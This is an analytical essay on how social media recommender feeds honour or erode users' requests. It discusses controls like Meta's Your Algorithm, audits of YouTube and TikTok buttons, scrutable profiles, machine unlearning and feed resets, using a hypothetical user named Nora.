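Adding an undo button meets Shneiderman's demand that actions be reversible, and it makes the software's mistakes less harmful. The software must announce the change clearly, because Nora can only use the button if she notices the change and knows that the button reverses it. Undo also works better the sooner she presses it, because restoring the old ranking doesn't reverse any change the new one has made to her taste.

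Software can also act freely within bounds that the user sets. Maes described an agent that sold second-hand goods in this way. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and take up to two months to sell it. The agent then haggled without consulting him. Nora could similarly allow one experimental clip in twenty and none after midnight. She wouldn't have to approve each clip, and the app could still surprise her.

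But bounds only help someone if they cover what matters to her. The student cared about the price, which is easy to state. If Nora limited gossip to ten minutes a night, the app could keep to the limit and still fill the rest of her evening with quarrels from reality shows.

### What to change without asking

A system can make minor changes automatically and ask before making major ones. *Living Dashboards* (An, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to dashboards, which are screens of charts showing, for instance, a company's sales. The software automatically shrinks and fades charts that a person neglects, and restores them when she uses them again. Before adding or removing a chart, it makes a recommendation with a reason and a preview, and waits for approval. Users can also reverse changes afterwards.

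Each chart has a focus score f between 0 and 1,000. The score decays with time, and activity such as clicking raises it:

f(t + Δt) = f(t) × 0.5^(Δt/τ) + u

Here τ is the time the score takes to halve when nobody uses the chart, and u is the credit for new activity. The chart's visibility is 0.25 + 0.75 × f/1000. In the trial τ was 45 seconds, so a full score of 1000 would drop to 250 after 90 seconds without use, and the chart would fade to about 44% visibility. It could never fade below 25%. It also kept its place on the screen, and its contrast returned as soon as the user pointed at it.

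Fading can reinforce itself, because people use a chart less when they can hardly see it. The software counters this by giving more credit for activity on a chart with a low score. Feeds have the same problem. If Nora's app rarely shows cookery, she has few chances to show that she still likes it, so the app could give extra weight to any cookery clip she does watch.

An and colleagues gave six people this dashboard and another six an ordinary one with an AI guide. The first group answered 55 of 60 questions about the data correctly, and the second group answered 43 correctly. But the AI in the new dashboard could also create charts and highlight useful ones, so the fading may not have contributed to the better result.

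People liked the fading when working with one chart and found it annoying when they had to compare several. Someone who is only reading a chart clicks very little, so the software faded charts that were still in use. Only three of the six people agreed that the shrinking suited the way they worked. The decay was made fast so that they would see it within an hour, and a slower version might have bothered them less. The sessions were too short for the software to recommend removing anything, so the trial didn't test how people respond to such recommendations.

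The division between presentation and content makes sense for a dashboard because a faded chart is still there, but it would mean little in a feed. Moving cookery clips to five-hundredth place would change only their order, yet Nora would never see them. A feed would need a rule based on the effect on the viewer. The app might choose freely among gossip clips but ask before it dropped a subject she used to watch or tried to interest her in a new one. Under that rule, the system Google tested would have needed a viewer's permission before it looked for new interests to give her.

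### Learning how much to ask

People differ in how often they want a system to consult them. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to learn this preference for each person. In their prototype, a language model builds a small application on request, such as an event planner, and attaches questions to it. Some questions appear as faint marks beside one part of the page, others as rough sketches or sets of alternatives, and some pause everything until the user replies.

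Twelve people used the prototype for three tasks each and responded to 139 of the 330 questions. They said that 63% of the preferences they rated had occurred to them only when they saw the question. This weakens one argument for silent adaptation. A person who can't describe a taste may still recognize it when she sees the options, so the software doesn't always have to infer it without asking her. But the options also influence people. In 79% of the cases where people expressed a preference through these questions, they picked one of the alternatives shown.

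Kim and colleagues argue that people's reactions to questions depend more on who they are than on what they are doing. Differences between participants accounted for 43% of the variation in how welcome the questions felt, and differences between tasks for only 4%. These results were not statistically significant, and they are weaker evidence than they seem. Sorting the 36 sessions by person gives twelve groups, while sorting them by task gives only three, and more groups account for more variation by chance. If the ratings were random, people would still be expected to account for about 31% of the variation and tasks for about 6%.

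There is slightly better evidence that each person's receptiveness is consistent across sessions. Participants' receptiveness in the first two sessions predicted their receptiveness in the third, with a correlation of 0.69.

Three of the twelve then used the prototype for three or four days. After three sessions, the prototype began to adapt its questions to a profile of how each person liked to be asked. The profile had six dimensions, including how noticeable, frequent and insistent the questions should be. A person's own history was about as useful as everyone's combined for predicting whether they would respond to a question. For two of the three, it was more useful than the combined history for predicting how they would feel about the question.

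All three broadly agreed with their profiles. They preferred adjusting the six dimensions with sliders over choosing individual question types, and they wanted one profile they could vary a little from task to task.

Results from so few people can show that the idea is workable, but not how accurate such profiles would be for others or whether they would stay accurate for months. The three had volunteered to come back, so they may have liked being asked more than most people do. The studies also did not compare the system with one that asked nothing, or one that asked everyone in the same way. Most of the questions were about page layout, where a wrong guess does little harm.

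The participants' comments are more informative than the scores. One wanted more questions because they helped him see what the system was doing. Another responded to only about half of them but found their presence reassuring. In the larger group, people found the questions they had ignored about as welcome as those they had acted on (3.97 and 3.98 out of 5). Software that counted only responses would have treated these people as wanting fewer questions. Kim and colleagues avoided some of this error by also surveying participants after every session, which a commercial app is unlikely to do.

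Suppose Nora's app learned how often to consult her from her behaviour alone. She ignores its questions on three evenings when she is tired, and the app infers that she prefers not to be asked. It then asks less often, which gives her fewer chances to correct it, and her record looks like that of a contented user.

Even if silent adaptation were perfectly accurate, the app would have to study Nora without telling her in order to detect whether she minds that. If she does, the app has already done what she objects to by the time it detects her objection.

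Asking is also an imposition, and someone who hates questions would have to put up with at least one. But she would know about it and could tell the app never to ask again, whereas someone who objects to silent learning may never discover that there was anything to refuse. This is a good reason to start with a question and let Nora see and change the resulting setting. But her views may change, and unless she has also said how often the app should check, the company will have to decide that for her.

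## Whether feed controls do what the user asks

Asking Nora what she wants helps only if the app acts on her answer. In 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began inviting people to describe in ordinary sentences what they want their feeds to show. Suppose Nora has spent a week watching videos of floods and earthquakes, and she types "fewer disaster videos". The software has to interpret her request, convert it into a form the ranking system can use, and combine it with her viewing history. Any of these steps can go wrong, and Nora sees only the resulting videos.

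### What the platforms offer

Meta calls its main control Your Algorithm. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated) describes a page that shows the user an AI-generated summary of the topics behind her recommendations. She can ask for more or less of a topic or add a new one. In December 2025 the control covered only Instagram's short videos, but since June 2026 each change she makes has applied across the whole app. Instagram labels posts it recommends because of a listed interest, for example "From Running".

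In October 2026, Facebook began to let users make plain-language requests about their recommendations. Meta promised that recommendations would adapt "within the same session" (Sunil, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, 2026). Facebook may also ask people who press "Interested" or "Not interested" what they liked or disliked about the post (Social Media Today, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026).

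TikTok (2025) introduced sliders called Manage Topics, which change how often the app recommends each of about a dozen broad subjects, such as travel and sports. Users can also filter out words they don't want to see. Engadget's *TikTok is making it easier to control what is (and isn't)* explains that AI now extends the filter to similar words.

YouTube has long had buttons marked "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". It has also tested a box called "Your Custom Feed", where people type what they want more or less of, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*. The same article describes Dear Algo, a feature that lets people on Threads, Meta's text-based network, post requests such as "less celebrity gossip". These posts are public, so some people may prefer not to make requests. Bluesky lets users switch to feeds built by independent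 developers, so someone whose feed doesn't reflect what she asked for can replace it without leaving the network.

Most of these controls let users choose topics, but many of the things people want from a feed aren't topics. When a reporter for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* asked for fewer "ads", Instagram returned an error, though it accepted "sponsored content". Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, points out that people can't use the control to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. A list of topics also has no obvious place for Nora's request that the company stop testing experimental clips on her.

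### From a sentence to a score

Ranking systems represent both posts and users as embeddings, which are lists of unlabelled numbers. Instagram says language models can now describe a cluster of similar posts in words. The company can therefore show people what the system has inferred about them, and people can reply in words too.

An app can misinterpret requests to see more or less of a topic. "Disaster videos" might mean news reports about floods, films about asteroids or clips of collapsing wedding cakes. After Engadget's reporter added "snowboarding" to the list of interests, the first clip was labelled "snowboarding" but showed freestyle skiing. The reporter also asked to see less "AI", and suspected that Instagram would remove videos about AI rather than videos made with it. Follow-up questions may catch some of these mistakes. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner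 (2026) also wants the app to explain how it has interpreted a request, so that the user can correct it.

Once the software has interpreted the request, it can treat it as a signal that raises or lowers a video's score, in which case other signals can outweigh it. It can also treat the request as a rule and remove the video whatever its score.

CTRL-Rec, a research system that Micah Carroll and colleagues described in 2025, uses people's written requests to help rank items. During training, a language model judges whether someone who made a given request would approve of a given item. Faster models learn to imitate those judgements, and the system adds their predictions to the other predictions that determine the ranking.

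Meta's plain-language controls also appear to work as signals. Trattner reports that Meta combines people's instructions with its existing signals. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, those signals can include how someone has engaged with similar content. Hutchinson (2026) adds in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that a newly added interest gets extra weight only "for a limited period".

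Facebook's older buttons, called "Show more" and "Show less" when they appeared in 2022, had a similar limit (Meta, *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed*). Meta said then that pressing "Show less" would "temporarily" lower a post's ranking score (Thurrott, *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*). The company already had thousands of other signals, and its engineers had noticed that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same. Those people may be in Nora's position with gossip.

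Some controls are closer to rules. According to Meta's *User Control*, people can hide suggested posts whose captions or hashtags contain chosen words, such as "steak" for a vegetarian, or stop suggested posts for 30 days. TikTok's word filter is also meant to block content, but the company says its topic sliders "won't eliminate any topics entirely".

Users can't always tell whether a control blocks content or only makes it less likely to appear. According to Netsafe's *Control your scroll*, a one-page guide to TikTok, similar videos "won't be recommended to you" after you press "not interested". If pressing the button only lowers those videos' scores, people who rely on the guide will expect more than they get.

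### How a topic comes back

The numbers in this illustration are invented, but they show how a signal can wear off. Suppose disaster videos have a score of 70 in Nora's profile, and the app regularly shows her any topic that scores at least 50. Her instruction subtracts 30 points, and each disaster clip she watches afterwards adds 2:

score = 70 − 30 + 2n

Here n is the number of disaster clips she has watched since giving the instruction. The score starts at 40, and disaster videos almost vanish from her feed. After she watches five clips, the score reaches 50 and the videos return. After fifteen, the score is back to 70, where it was before she gave the instruction.

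Nora doesn't have to search for those five clips, because the app still shows her an occasional disaster video to test her interest. If one video in a hundred is about a disaster and she watches them all, she will reach the fifth within 500 videos, which is less than three hours of twenty-second clips. Her instruction would last longer if skipping a clip also counted. If each skip took off a point and she watched every other disaster clip, the topic would return after seventeen of them instead of five.

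A temporary signal can wear off even if she watches no disaster clips at all. Suppose the 30-point deduction halves every week. After t days the score is

score = 70 − 30 × 0.5^(t/7)

This reaches 50 after just over four days, so Nora would see floods again on the fifth day without doing anything to prompt it.

If Nora set a rule against disaster videos, the app would discard them before scoring the rest until she revoked the rule. It would keep discarding them even if she watched one that a friend sent her. But the rule depends heavily on how well the app recognizes what to block. A filter for the word "flood" would hide a concert review that mentions a flood of applause and miss an uncaptioned video of a flooded street. A rule that works as intended can also hide something Nora might want to see, such as a report about rising water in her own town.

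### Last month's viewing against today's request

Trattner, who researches news recommenders, gives the example of someone whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks she reads everything about it and watches explainer videos. The results are reassuring and both move on, but her feed may keep showing her material about the illness. Her viewing record doesn't show that she was only worried about her friend. Trattner asks why what people did last month should count for more than what they deliberately ask for today.

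Companies do have some reason to let behaviour weaken an instruction, because people change their minds and forget old settings. If Nora bought a house by a river, she might start watching flood videos for good reasons and not remember that she had once asked for fewer. Her original request might also have come from passing irritation, which carries little weight in the argument from autonomy.

But the app can ask her before letting her viewing override her decision. It could tell her that she has watched several disaster videos since she asked for fewer, and offer to keep or lift the limit, preferably in the morning rather than late at night.

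In 2023 the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported a case in which a feed handled such a conflict badly. Tech and Social Cohesion recounts that Facebook kept showing distressing medical content to a user with health anxiety after more than 100 requests for "less of this". If each request had permanently taken 30 points off the whole topic, as in the first illustration, a hundred requests would have pushed it far down the feed. Perhaps each request affected little beyond a single post, expired quickly, or counted for less than the time the user spent looking at such posts. Anxious people may linger on frightening posts, so a system that relies on viewing time could serve them worst when they most need the control to work. A single case can't show how often this happens.

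Trattner proposes giving each request a clear scope and duration. The app should let people choose whether to see less of a topic, pause it for a month or exclude it until further notice. A pause should last for the stated period, even if the user reads an article on the topic in the meantime. Trattner would let a milder "show less" option keep adapting to users' behaviour, provided they understand that it does.

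Scope matters because a user may want less of a subject, a source or a style of coverage without wanting less of the other two. Nora may want fewer recommended disaster videos but still want to see everything from the local newspaper she follows, and to find its flood reports when she searches. Trattner also wants the app to show what will replace the videos it removes. If it replaced flood videos with car crash videos, it would follow Nora's literal request without giving her what she wanted.

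A general reset doesn't solve the problem, because it also discards useful preferences, and the app then starts learning from behaviour again. Nora may be happy for the app to discover new interests but object to it rebuilding one she has rejected. That is a preference about influence, and the app can follow it only if it stores her rejection. Meta let people's choice of a feed without profiling lapse, and a Dutch court ordered it to make that choice persist.

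### What audits have found

The best-known audit of feed controls is Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), which tested YouTube. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to videos and recorded over 500 million recommendations. Depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group, pressing the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel", a request to remove a video from the viewing history or, in the comparison group, nothing.

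The researchers then measured how often YouTube went on to recommend videos similar to the ones people had rejected. People judged the similarity of a sample of video pairs, and a machine-learning model trained on their judgements classified the rest. Compared with giving no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, a dislike prevented 12% and "Not interested" prevented 11%. YouTube replied that it deliberately doesn't let its controls filter out whole topics or viewpoints. That policy may be defensible, but someone who presses "Not interested" could easily expect it to block more of these videos.

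Liu, Wu and Resnick reached a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024). They used automated accounts, each of which watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly used a single method to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays.

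These two results may be compatible. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and didn't go back to watching the topic between presses. Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube as they liked, so their later viewing could work against their requests, as it does in the illustration with Nora. If this is the explanation, the button works well for people who use it persistently and stop watching what they rejected, but poorly for people who need help resisting it. The true difference may also be smaller than the reported one, because Mozilla counted any recommendation that resembled a rejected video, while Liu and colleagues counted videos on a few assigned topics.

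Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and found that 44% had never heard of the "Not interested" button.

Both audits came before the plain-language controls of 2026, which may well do better. Engadget's reporter was surprised by how quickly Instagram adjusted, but the trial was too brief to show whether this was a temporary boost or a lasting change. Instagram's labels don't help much either. Nora can see "From Running" on a post and conclude that the app received her request for running videos, but she can't tell how many disaster videos it left out, because nothing in the feed marks them.

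### Satisfied users and controls that do nothing

Asking users whether they like feed controls reveals little about whether the controls work. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied this through interviews and an online experiment, using an experimental social media feed. Some participants had working settings that changed the order of posts, and others had settings with random effects. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked.

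Participants often blamed themselves when the feed didn't do what they expected, even if their settings were random. A company that relied on complaints would therefore receive too few. Someone who assumes she chose the wrong slider position will try another, and may never suspect that the slider does nothing.

Even a sincere and attentive user could easily be misled about whether a control works. Nora is most likely to ask for fewer disaster videos just after a major earthquake, when her feed is full of them. Two weeks later everyone's feed will have fewer, and she will credit the control even if it did nothing. A control can also please people by showing them something more entertaining for an hour before the unwanted videos return.

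A control can also work and leave the user less satisfied. If Nora asked the app to remove gossip and it did, she might be bored and rate the feed lower than before.

This limits what we can conclude from favourable studies of new designs. Tech and Social Cohesion cites CTRL-Rec as evidence that people who type requests feel more satisfied and more in control than people with only menus or sliders. That is a good reason to let people type requests, but it doesn't show that a feed would still follow them after the user had spent a month watching things that went against them.

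Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed 19 people an interactive mock-up that looked like TikTok. Sliders set how much each type of data counted, including a person's searches, clicks and friends' activities. Another setting determined whether recent or long-term behaviour mattered more. Coloured icons showed which data had contributed most to each recommendation, and a "data diary" linked the user's actions to changes in what the app recommended.

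Wu and colleagues found that these features helped people understand personalization and trust the system. But the mock-up only simulated an app, so the controls people trusted had no real feed to change. The icons and the diary are still promising, because in a working app they would give people some evidence to check. Nora could turn down the weight of her clicks and then see whether fewer icons appeared in the colour for clicks, though she would have to trust the company to colour them honestly.

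### A test that could show whether a control works

To find out whether "fewer disaster videos" does anything, a researcher needs to know what the feed would have contained without the request. Mozilla's design provides this, and a stronger version for the new controls might run as follows:

1. Recruit people who want fewer disaster videos and who agree that the app may withhold their request for the length of the study.
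2. Let all of them make the same request on the same screen. Randomly pass on half of the requests and withhold the rest.
3. Record every video the app recommends for three months, including those people skip.
4. Have raters who don't know which group a person is in decide which videos are about disasters, using a definition written beforehand.
5. Compare the groups' share of disaster videos each week, and check whether the topic returns before the date the app promised.

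Without a comparison group, a study can overstate the effect of a control. Suppose disaster videos made up 12 in every 100 recommendations at the start. A month later they make up 6 in 100 for the people whose requests the app received, and 7 in 100 for the others. The request removed only one video in 100, and the other five disappeared because the news had changed. Looking only at the first group would suggest that the control had halved the number of disaster videos.

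The researcher should also record what replaced the disaster videos and whether posts from accounts people follow disappeared with them. Trattner also proposes checking whether people understand the new feed and can change their choices again. It is still worth asking both groups how satisfied they are, because comparing their answers would show how much satisfaction comes from what the control does and how much from having made a request.

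This experiment wouldn't show whether the app treats the request as a rule or as a signal that viewing can outweigh, but a test with automated accounts could. Each account would make the same request, then watch zero, five or twenty disaster clips through links from outside the feed, so that it watched exactly the intended number. If the app treats the request as a rule, the topic should stay out of every account's feed. If the app treats it as a signal, the topic should return sooner for accounts that watched more clips. If the topic returns at the same time for every account, including those that watched none, the request has probably expired.

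## Seeing and undoing an inferred profile

When Nora asks for fewer disaster videos, she gives the app new information about herself, but she doesn't get to see what it had already inferred, some of which may be wrong. Suppose her sister is getting divorced, and Nora spends two weeks watching lawyers and counsellors explain how divorce works. The app infers that Nora herself is interested in divorce. She might want to see that inference, remove it, and be sure the app won't make it again the next time her sister sends her a video.

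### A profile without words

Recommenders often store such conclusions as embeddings, and nobody can simply label the numbers in them, because individually the numbers often don't stand for anything. In a simple recommender, each user has a list of numbers and so does each video. The software multiplies Nora's first number by the video's first number, her second by the video's second, and so on, and adds up the results to predict how much she will like the video. Here are two versions of a recommender with only two numbers per list:

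| | Tidy version | Mixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Gossip clip | (3, 0) | (1.8, −2.4) |
| Cookery clip | (0, 4) | (3.2, 2.4) |
| Prediction for gossip | 6 | 6 |
| Prediction for cookery | 4 | 4 |

In the tidy version, Nora's numbers seem to measure her taste for gossip and for cookery. The mixed version makes the same predictions, but its prediction for each clip depends on both numbers, and one of Nora's is negative. Training rewards only good predictions, so it doesn't steer the system toward the version that people can read. Real systems use much longer lists of numbers and more complicated formulas.

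A company that wants to show Nora her profile can write a summary afterwards of what the numbers seem to mean, or it can make the recommender work from a profile she can read. A summary written afterwards may be unfaithful, meaning it misdescribes what the recommendations are based on. Nora could read that she likes travel, delete the entry and get the same videos as before, because the ranking never used it. If the recommender works from the readable profile, her edit at least changes something the ranking depends on.

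### Summaries written afterwards

Facebook was early to show people the part of their profile that it used for advertising. In 2018 the Pew Research Center directed 963 American adults with Facebook accounts to the page that listed the interests and traits Facebook had assigned to them. About three quarters (74%) hadn't known about the list. Pew reported in January 2019 that 59% thought it described them at least somewhat accurately, 27% thought it didn't, and 51% were uncomfortable with Facebook having compiled it. Evidently some people objected to the list even though they thought it was at least somewhat accurate.

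These people could judge whether the list fitted them, but not whether it was complete or how Facebook used it. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) examined both questions in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. Thirty-five volunteers installed a browser extension that collected 26,173 advertisements and Facebook's explanations of why the volunteers were seeing them. The researchers also bought advertisements aimed at the volunteers, so they could compare Facebook's explanations of these advertisements with the targeting they had requested.

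Facebook named at most one of the advertiser's chosen attributes in each explanation, and it tended to pick the most common one. A firm that wanted to reach people going through a divorce might therefore have hidden that criterion by also requiring an interest in music. Nora would have read that she saw the advertisement because she likes music. Some explanations suggested attributes that the advertiser hadn't used.

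The list of inferred interests also had gaps. It often omitted the actions that had led to an entry, and it left out everything from data brokers, which collect and sell information about people. Yet of the 1,121 attributes that advertisers could use to target Americans, 507 came from sources outside Facebook. Advertisers on Meta's platforms now leave more of the targeting to AI, so a list of the advertiser's choices explains even less than before.

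Explanations of recommended videos can also be wrong. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated accounts to check the reasons TikTok gives. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it recommended to one account with "You commented on similar videos", though that account had never posted a comment. Someone who believed this explanation might stop commenting to change her feed and see no difference.

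### Profiles that the recommender uses

Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has worked on the alternative since the 1990s. She calls a user model "scrutable" if the person it describes can examine it and find out how it affects the software. Her toolkit for building such models stored evidence rather than conclusions, along with the source of each piece, such as the person's behaviour or her own statement. A program weighed the evidence when it needed a conclusion. Users could look up the evidence behind a conclusion and add evidence against it. In Nora's case, an entry about divorce might list thirty videos, and she could add that she had watched them for her sister.

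Designers of these early models had to decide in advance what a model could contain, such as whether someone knew a certain command in a text editor. That is hard for a feed that covers every subject. Language models made it much easier because they can describe almost any taste in ordinary sentences. In 2022, Filip Radlinski and colleagues proposed that recommenders work from such descriptions. Most studies have found recommenders that do this about as accurate as existing ones, and sometimes more accurate, according to *SteerEval* (2026).

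Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, built a system of this kind for films, clothes and music. For films it works in four steps:

1. An AI model watches each film's trailer and writes a short description, without knowing the title.
2. A language model reads the descriptions of all the films a person chose and writes a profile of her taste.
3. Another model converts the profile into a list of numbers. Its training teaches it to predict the genres of the films she chose, and to produce a list close to the one that an ordinary recommender would have given her.
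4. A copy of the ordinary recommender's scoring component, which has had some further training, uses the list to rank films.

Numbers still do the ranking, but the software calculates them from the text, so an edit to the text changes them.

This costs some accuracy. Öncel and colleagues made readable versions of seven existing recommenders and measured how near the top of a list of 100 each one placed things that people had really chosen. Their results give these scores for the readable versions, as a percentage of the originals':

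| | Films | Clothes | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each readable version against its own original | 94–97% | 82–97% | 68–91% |
| Best readable version against best original | 96% | 82% | 73% |
| The same, with a language model converting the profile | 97% | 93% | 83% |

A company would otherwise use its best recommender, so the comparison between the best versions probably matters most to it. The loss is small for films and much larger for music. A few paragraphs can record that someone likes slow, sad folk songs, but they can hardly record which of 31,000 songs she would choose. Using a language model to convert the profile recovered part of the loss, so the gap may shrink further as these models improve.

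To check that the profile affected which films ranked highest, Öncel and colleagues had a language model remove every mention of one genre from people's profiles, or add a single mention of a new one. Removing a genre generally lowered its share of the top twenty films, and adding one generally raised it. The edits had less effect on common genres such as drama, which covers half the films.

The standard version didn't consistently recommend less horror when the language model changed "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror". Only a version trained on profiles that included dislikes did. Nora might therefore write "I dislike gossip" in a profile and find that the software responded mainly to the word "gossip".

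For people with a viewing history, the system can replace the text profile with numbers calculated directly from that history, which makes its recommendations more accurate. If a company did this, the profile it showed Nora would no longer determine her feed.

Even a recommender that always uses the profile can ignore the tastes described in it. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, found this in an earlier system that predicts star ratings from a written profile. They changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime and mystery thrillers, and had the system rate 330 films before and after. Its ratings rose by an average of 0.07 points, with no significant difference between romances, action films and crime films. The share of crime films among the top fifty went only from 28% to 30%. The system behaved roughly as if

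predicted rating = a + b

where a depends only on the profile and b only on the film. Editing the profile changes a, which moves every film up or down together and leaves their order alone.

Mamie and van den Bergh trace the fault to the system's training. It learned to predict ratings for films people had chosen and reviewed, so it saw no examples of films someone would never pick. When they mixed one film a person liked with 99 others, the system ranked it only slightly better than chance. They think training the system to rank films would probably help, but they haven't tested this.

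Nora couldn't detect such a fault by reading her profile. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music listeners in which people's sense of how well a profile represented them correlated only weakly with how good its recommendations were. Testing whether a profile is faithful requires editing it and checking whether the recommendations change to match.

### The list behind Your Algorithm

Instagram's Your Algorithm page shows people a list of their inferred interests. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it. A language model proposes interests from a person's recent activity, and the software keeps those it can match to enough of what she did. It shows her part of the resulting list. It also uses the interests to find videos, for example by searching for an interest by name or for videos similar to the ones that supported it.

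Guo and colleagues asked 393 users to review their lists, and the users rated about 88.5% of 7,261 interests as accurate. Of the entries they rejected, 41% came from videos they had watched without being interested in the subject, and 29% were interests they no longer had. Nora's divorce entry would fit either description. Requiring more activity before listing an interest wouldn't prevent this mistake, because even thirty videos are poor evidence of why she watched them.

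The list does affect the feed. In a randomized experiment, Guo and colleagues switched off the components that act on interests people add themselves, and the share of new interests that got a matching video on the same day fell by 33.5 percentage points.

But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the list doesn't reveal everything the recommender has learned. The software could match only 54% of the activity in people's histories with any interest it had kept. If divorce isn't on Nora's list, the app may still have learned something about it.

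### What there is to undo

Suppose Nora does find "divorce" on her list. By then, her two weeks of viewing may have left traces in several places:

- The viewing records show which videos she watched and for how long.
- The inferred interest is the entry in her profile.
- The trained model has learned from her viewing, along with that of millions of other people.
- Copies may exist in the company's advertising system, at another company, or in the memory of an AI assistant.
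- Nora herself may have changed. For instance, she may have begun to wonder about her own marriage.

A remedy for one of these often leaves the others alone. The table shows what each remedy would normally do:

| | Viewing records | Inferred interest | Trained model | Copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting or removing the entry | Remain | Changes or goes | Unchanged | Usually remain |
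| Deleting the viewing records | Go | May remain for a while | Unchanged | Usually remain |
| Resetting recommendations | Often remain | Goes, at least from the feed | Unchanged | Usually remain |
| Machine unlearning | Need separate deletion | Needs separate deletion | Loses her contribution | Usually remain |

None of them reverses a change in Nora.

Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) promised that people could clear their recommendations in a few taps and "start fresh". However, *Instagram feed filled with junk?* (Morris, 2024) reported that the reset doesn't delete a person's data or change how the company serves advertisements. Social Media Today adds that Instagram keeps information about people's activity and interests to target advertisements. Nora could therefore reset her feed and stop seeing divorce videos, but still get advertisements for divorce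 lawyers.

Deleting Nora's records also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. Machine unlearning means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never used her data. The surest method is to retrain the model without that data, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, proposes dividing the training data among several smaller models and combining their predictions. The company could then remove Nora's data by retraining only the smaller model that had used it. Other methods adjust the finished model instead, but it is harder to verify that they have removed everything.

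Unlearning would do little about Nora's complaint, however well it worked. The model has learned from millions of other people that viewers who finish several clips about divorce tend to watch more of them. Without Nora's data it would predict this almost as well, and it would make the same inference about her from the next few clips she watched. Unlearning helps people who don't want a model to retain anything learned from their data, but it doesn't stop a company from applying the model to them.

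### How a deleted conclusion comes back

A rejected topic can return whenever someone watches it again. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested this on TikTok with automated accounts. Each account first watched every video it received on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting). The topic soon made up 38% to 45% of a 200-video feed, compared with 9% or less for an account that skipped everything.

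The researchers then copied each account's viewing history into several new accounts, so that they could compare different treatments of the same history. For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped videos on the topic and others pressed "Not interested" on them. Both methods made the topic appear less often, and the button usually worked better. After that, some accounts went back to watching these videos while others kept rejecting them.

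Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if an account that resumed watching a topic received significantly more of it than an account that kept rejecting it. Relapses occurred in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after "Not interested". They were most common for cooking and least common for sports betting. Real users also like, share and follow, and they have more than one interest, so their relapse rates could be quite different.

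It is unclear whether TikTok had kept the old interest or inferred it again from the new viewing. A comparison with fresh accounts that began watching the topic could help settle this. If the topic came back faster than it grew on the fresh accounts, some of the old interest had probably survived. If it came back more slowly, TikTok was still taking the rejection into account. More thorough deletion would help Nora only if the old interest had survived.

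If the app can infer the interest again from new viewing, the company has to store Nora's rejection and check it each time the software updates her profile. Deleting everything the app holds about Nora and divorce would also delete the record that she had rejected the subject. According to Guo and colleagues, Meta's system keeps its record of the interests that people remove or turn down separate from its inferences. Later inferences can't overwrite these choices, which last until the person changes them.

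Storing the rejection doesn't guarantee that divorce videos will stay out of the feed, because the software also has to recognize which videos are about divorce. Guo and colleagues tested an extra step that pushes down ordinary recommendations resembling a rejected interest. Compared with the existing filter alone, this step reduced the share of rejected interests that reappeared by 12% on the same day and by 24% at 28 days, so the existing filter had been missing some. They report only these relative reductions, not how often rejected interests reappeared.

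A reset can make matters worse if it erases people's rejections along with everything else. Someone who used such a reset to get rid of divorce videos could start seeing the gossip she had spent a year rejecting. A better reset would let her keep her rejections and clear the rest. Meta didn't say in its announcement whether Instagram's reset keeps earlier "Not interested" marks.

Trattner notes that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent feed resets. The same problem affects these resets, because a feed that starts learning again from the next video can rebuild the old profile within days. A reset can be permanent only if the app stops profiling the person or keeps a record of which inferences it must not make again.

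Keeping a record that a user has rejected a topic can itself be intrusive. A user's instruction never to show her anything about miscarriage may reveal more about her than the videos she came across. The company can limit the harm by using the instruction only to filter her feed and keeping it from advertisers. Some people would still rather risk seeing the topic again than have the company store the instruction, so the app should let them choose.

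### What a readable profile can cost

People seem to want to see their profiles. In Luria (2022), *This is Transparency to Me*, thirty social media users helped design reports about recommendation algorithms. They wanted to know what companies collect and infer about them, whether companies share it, and whether users can change it. A page that shows Nora all this also creates some risks.

One risk is that other people may read the page. Anyone who picks up Nora's unlocked phone could look through her viewing history, but that takes time and some interpretation. A page that lists divorce among her main interests takes a second to read, and her husband could draw the same false conclusion as the app. The company can require a password to open the page. That won't protect someone whose partner demands to see it, so users also need a way to remove an entry without leaving a visible trace.

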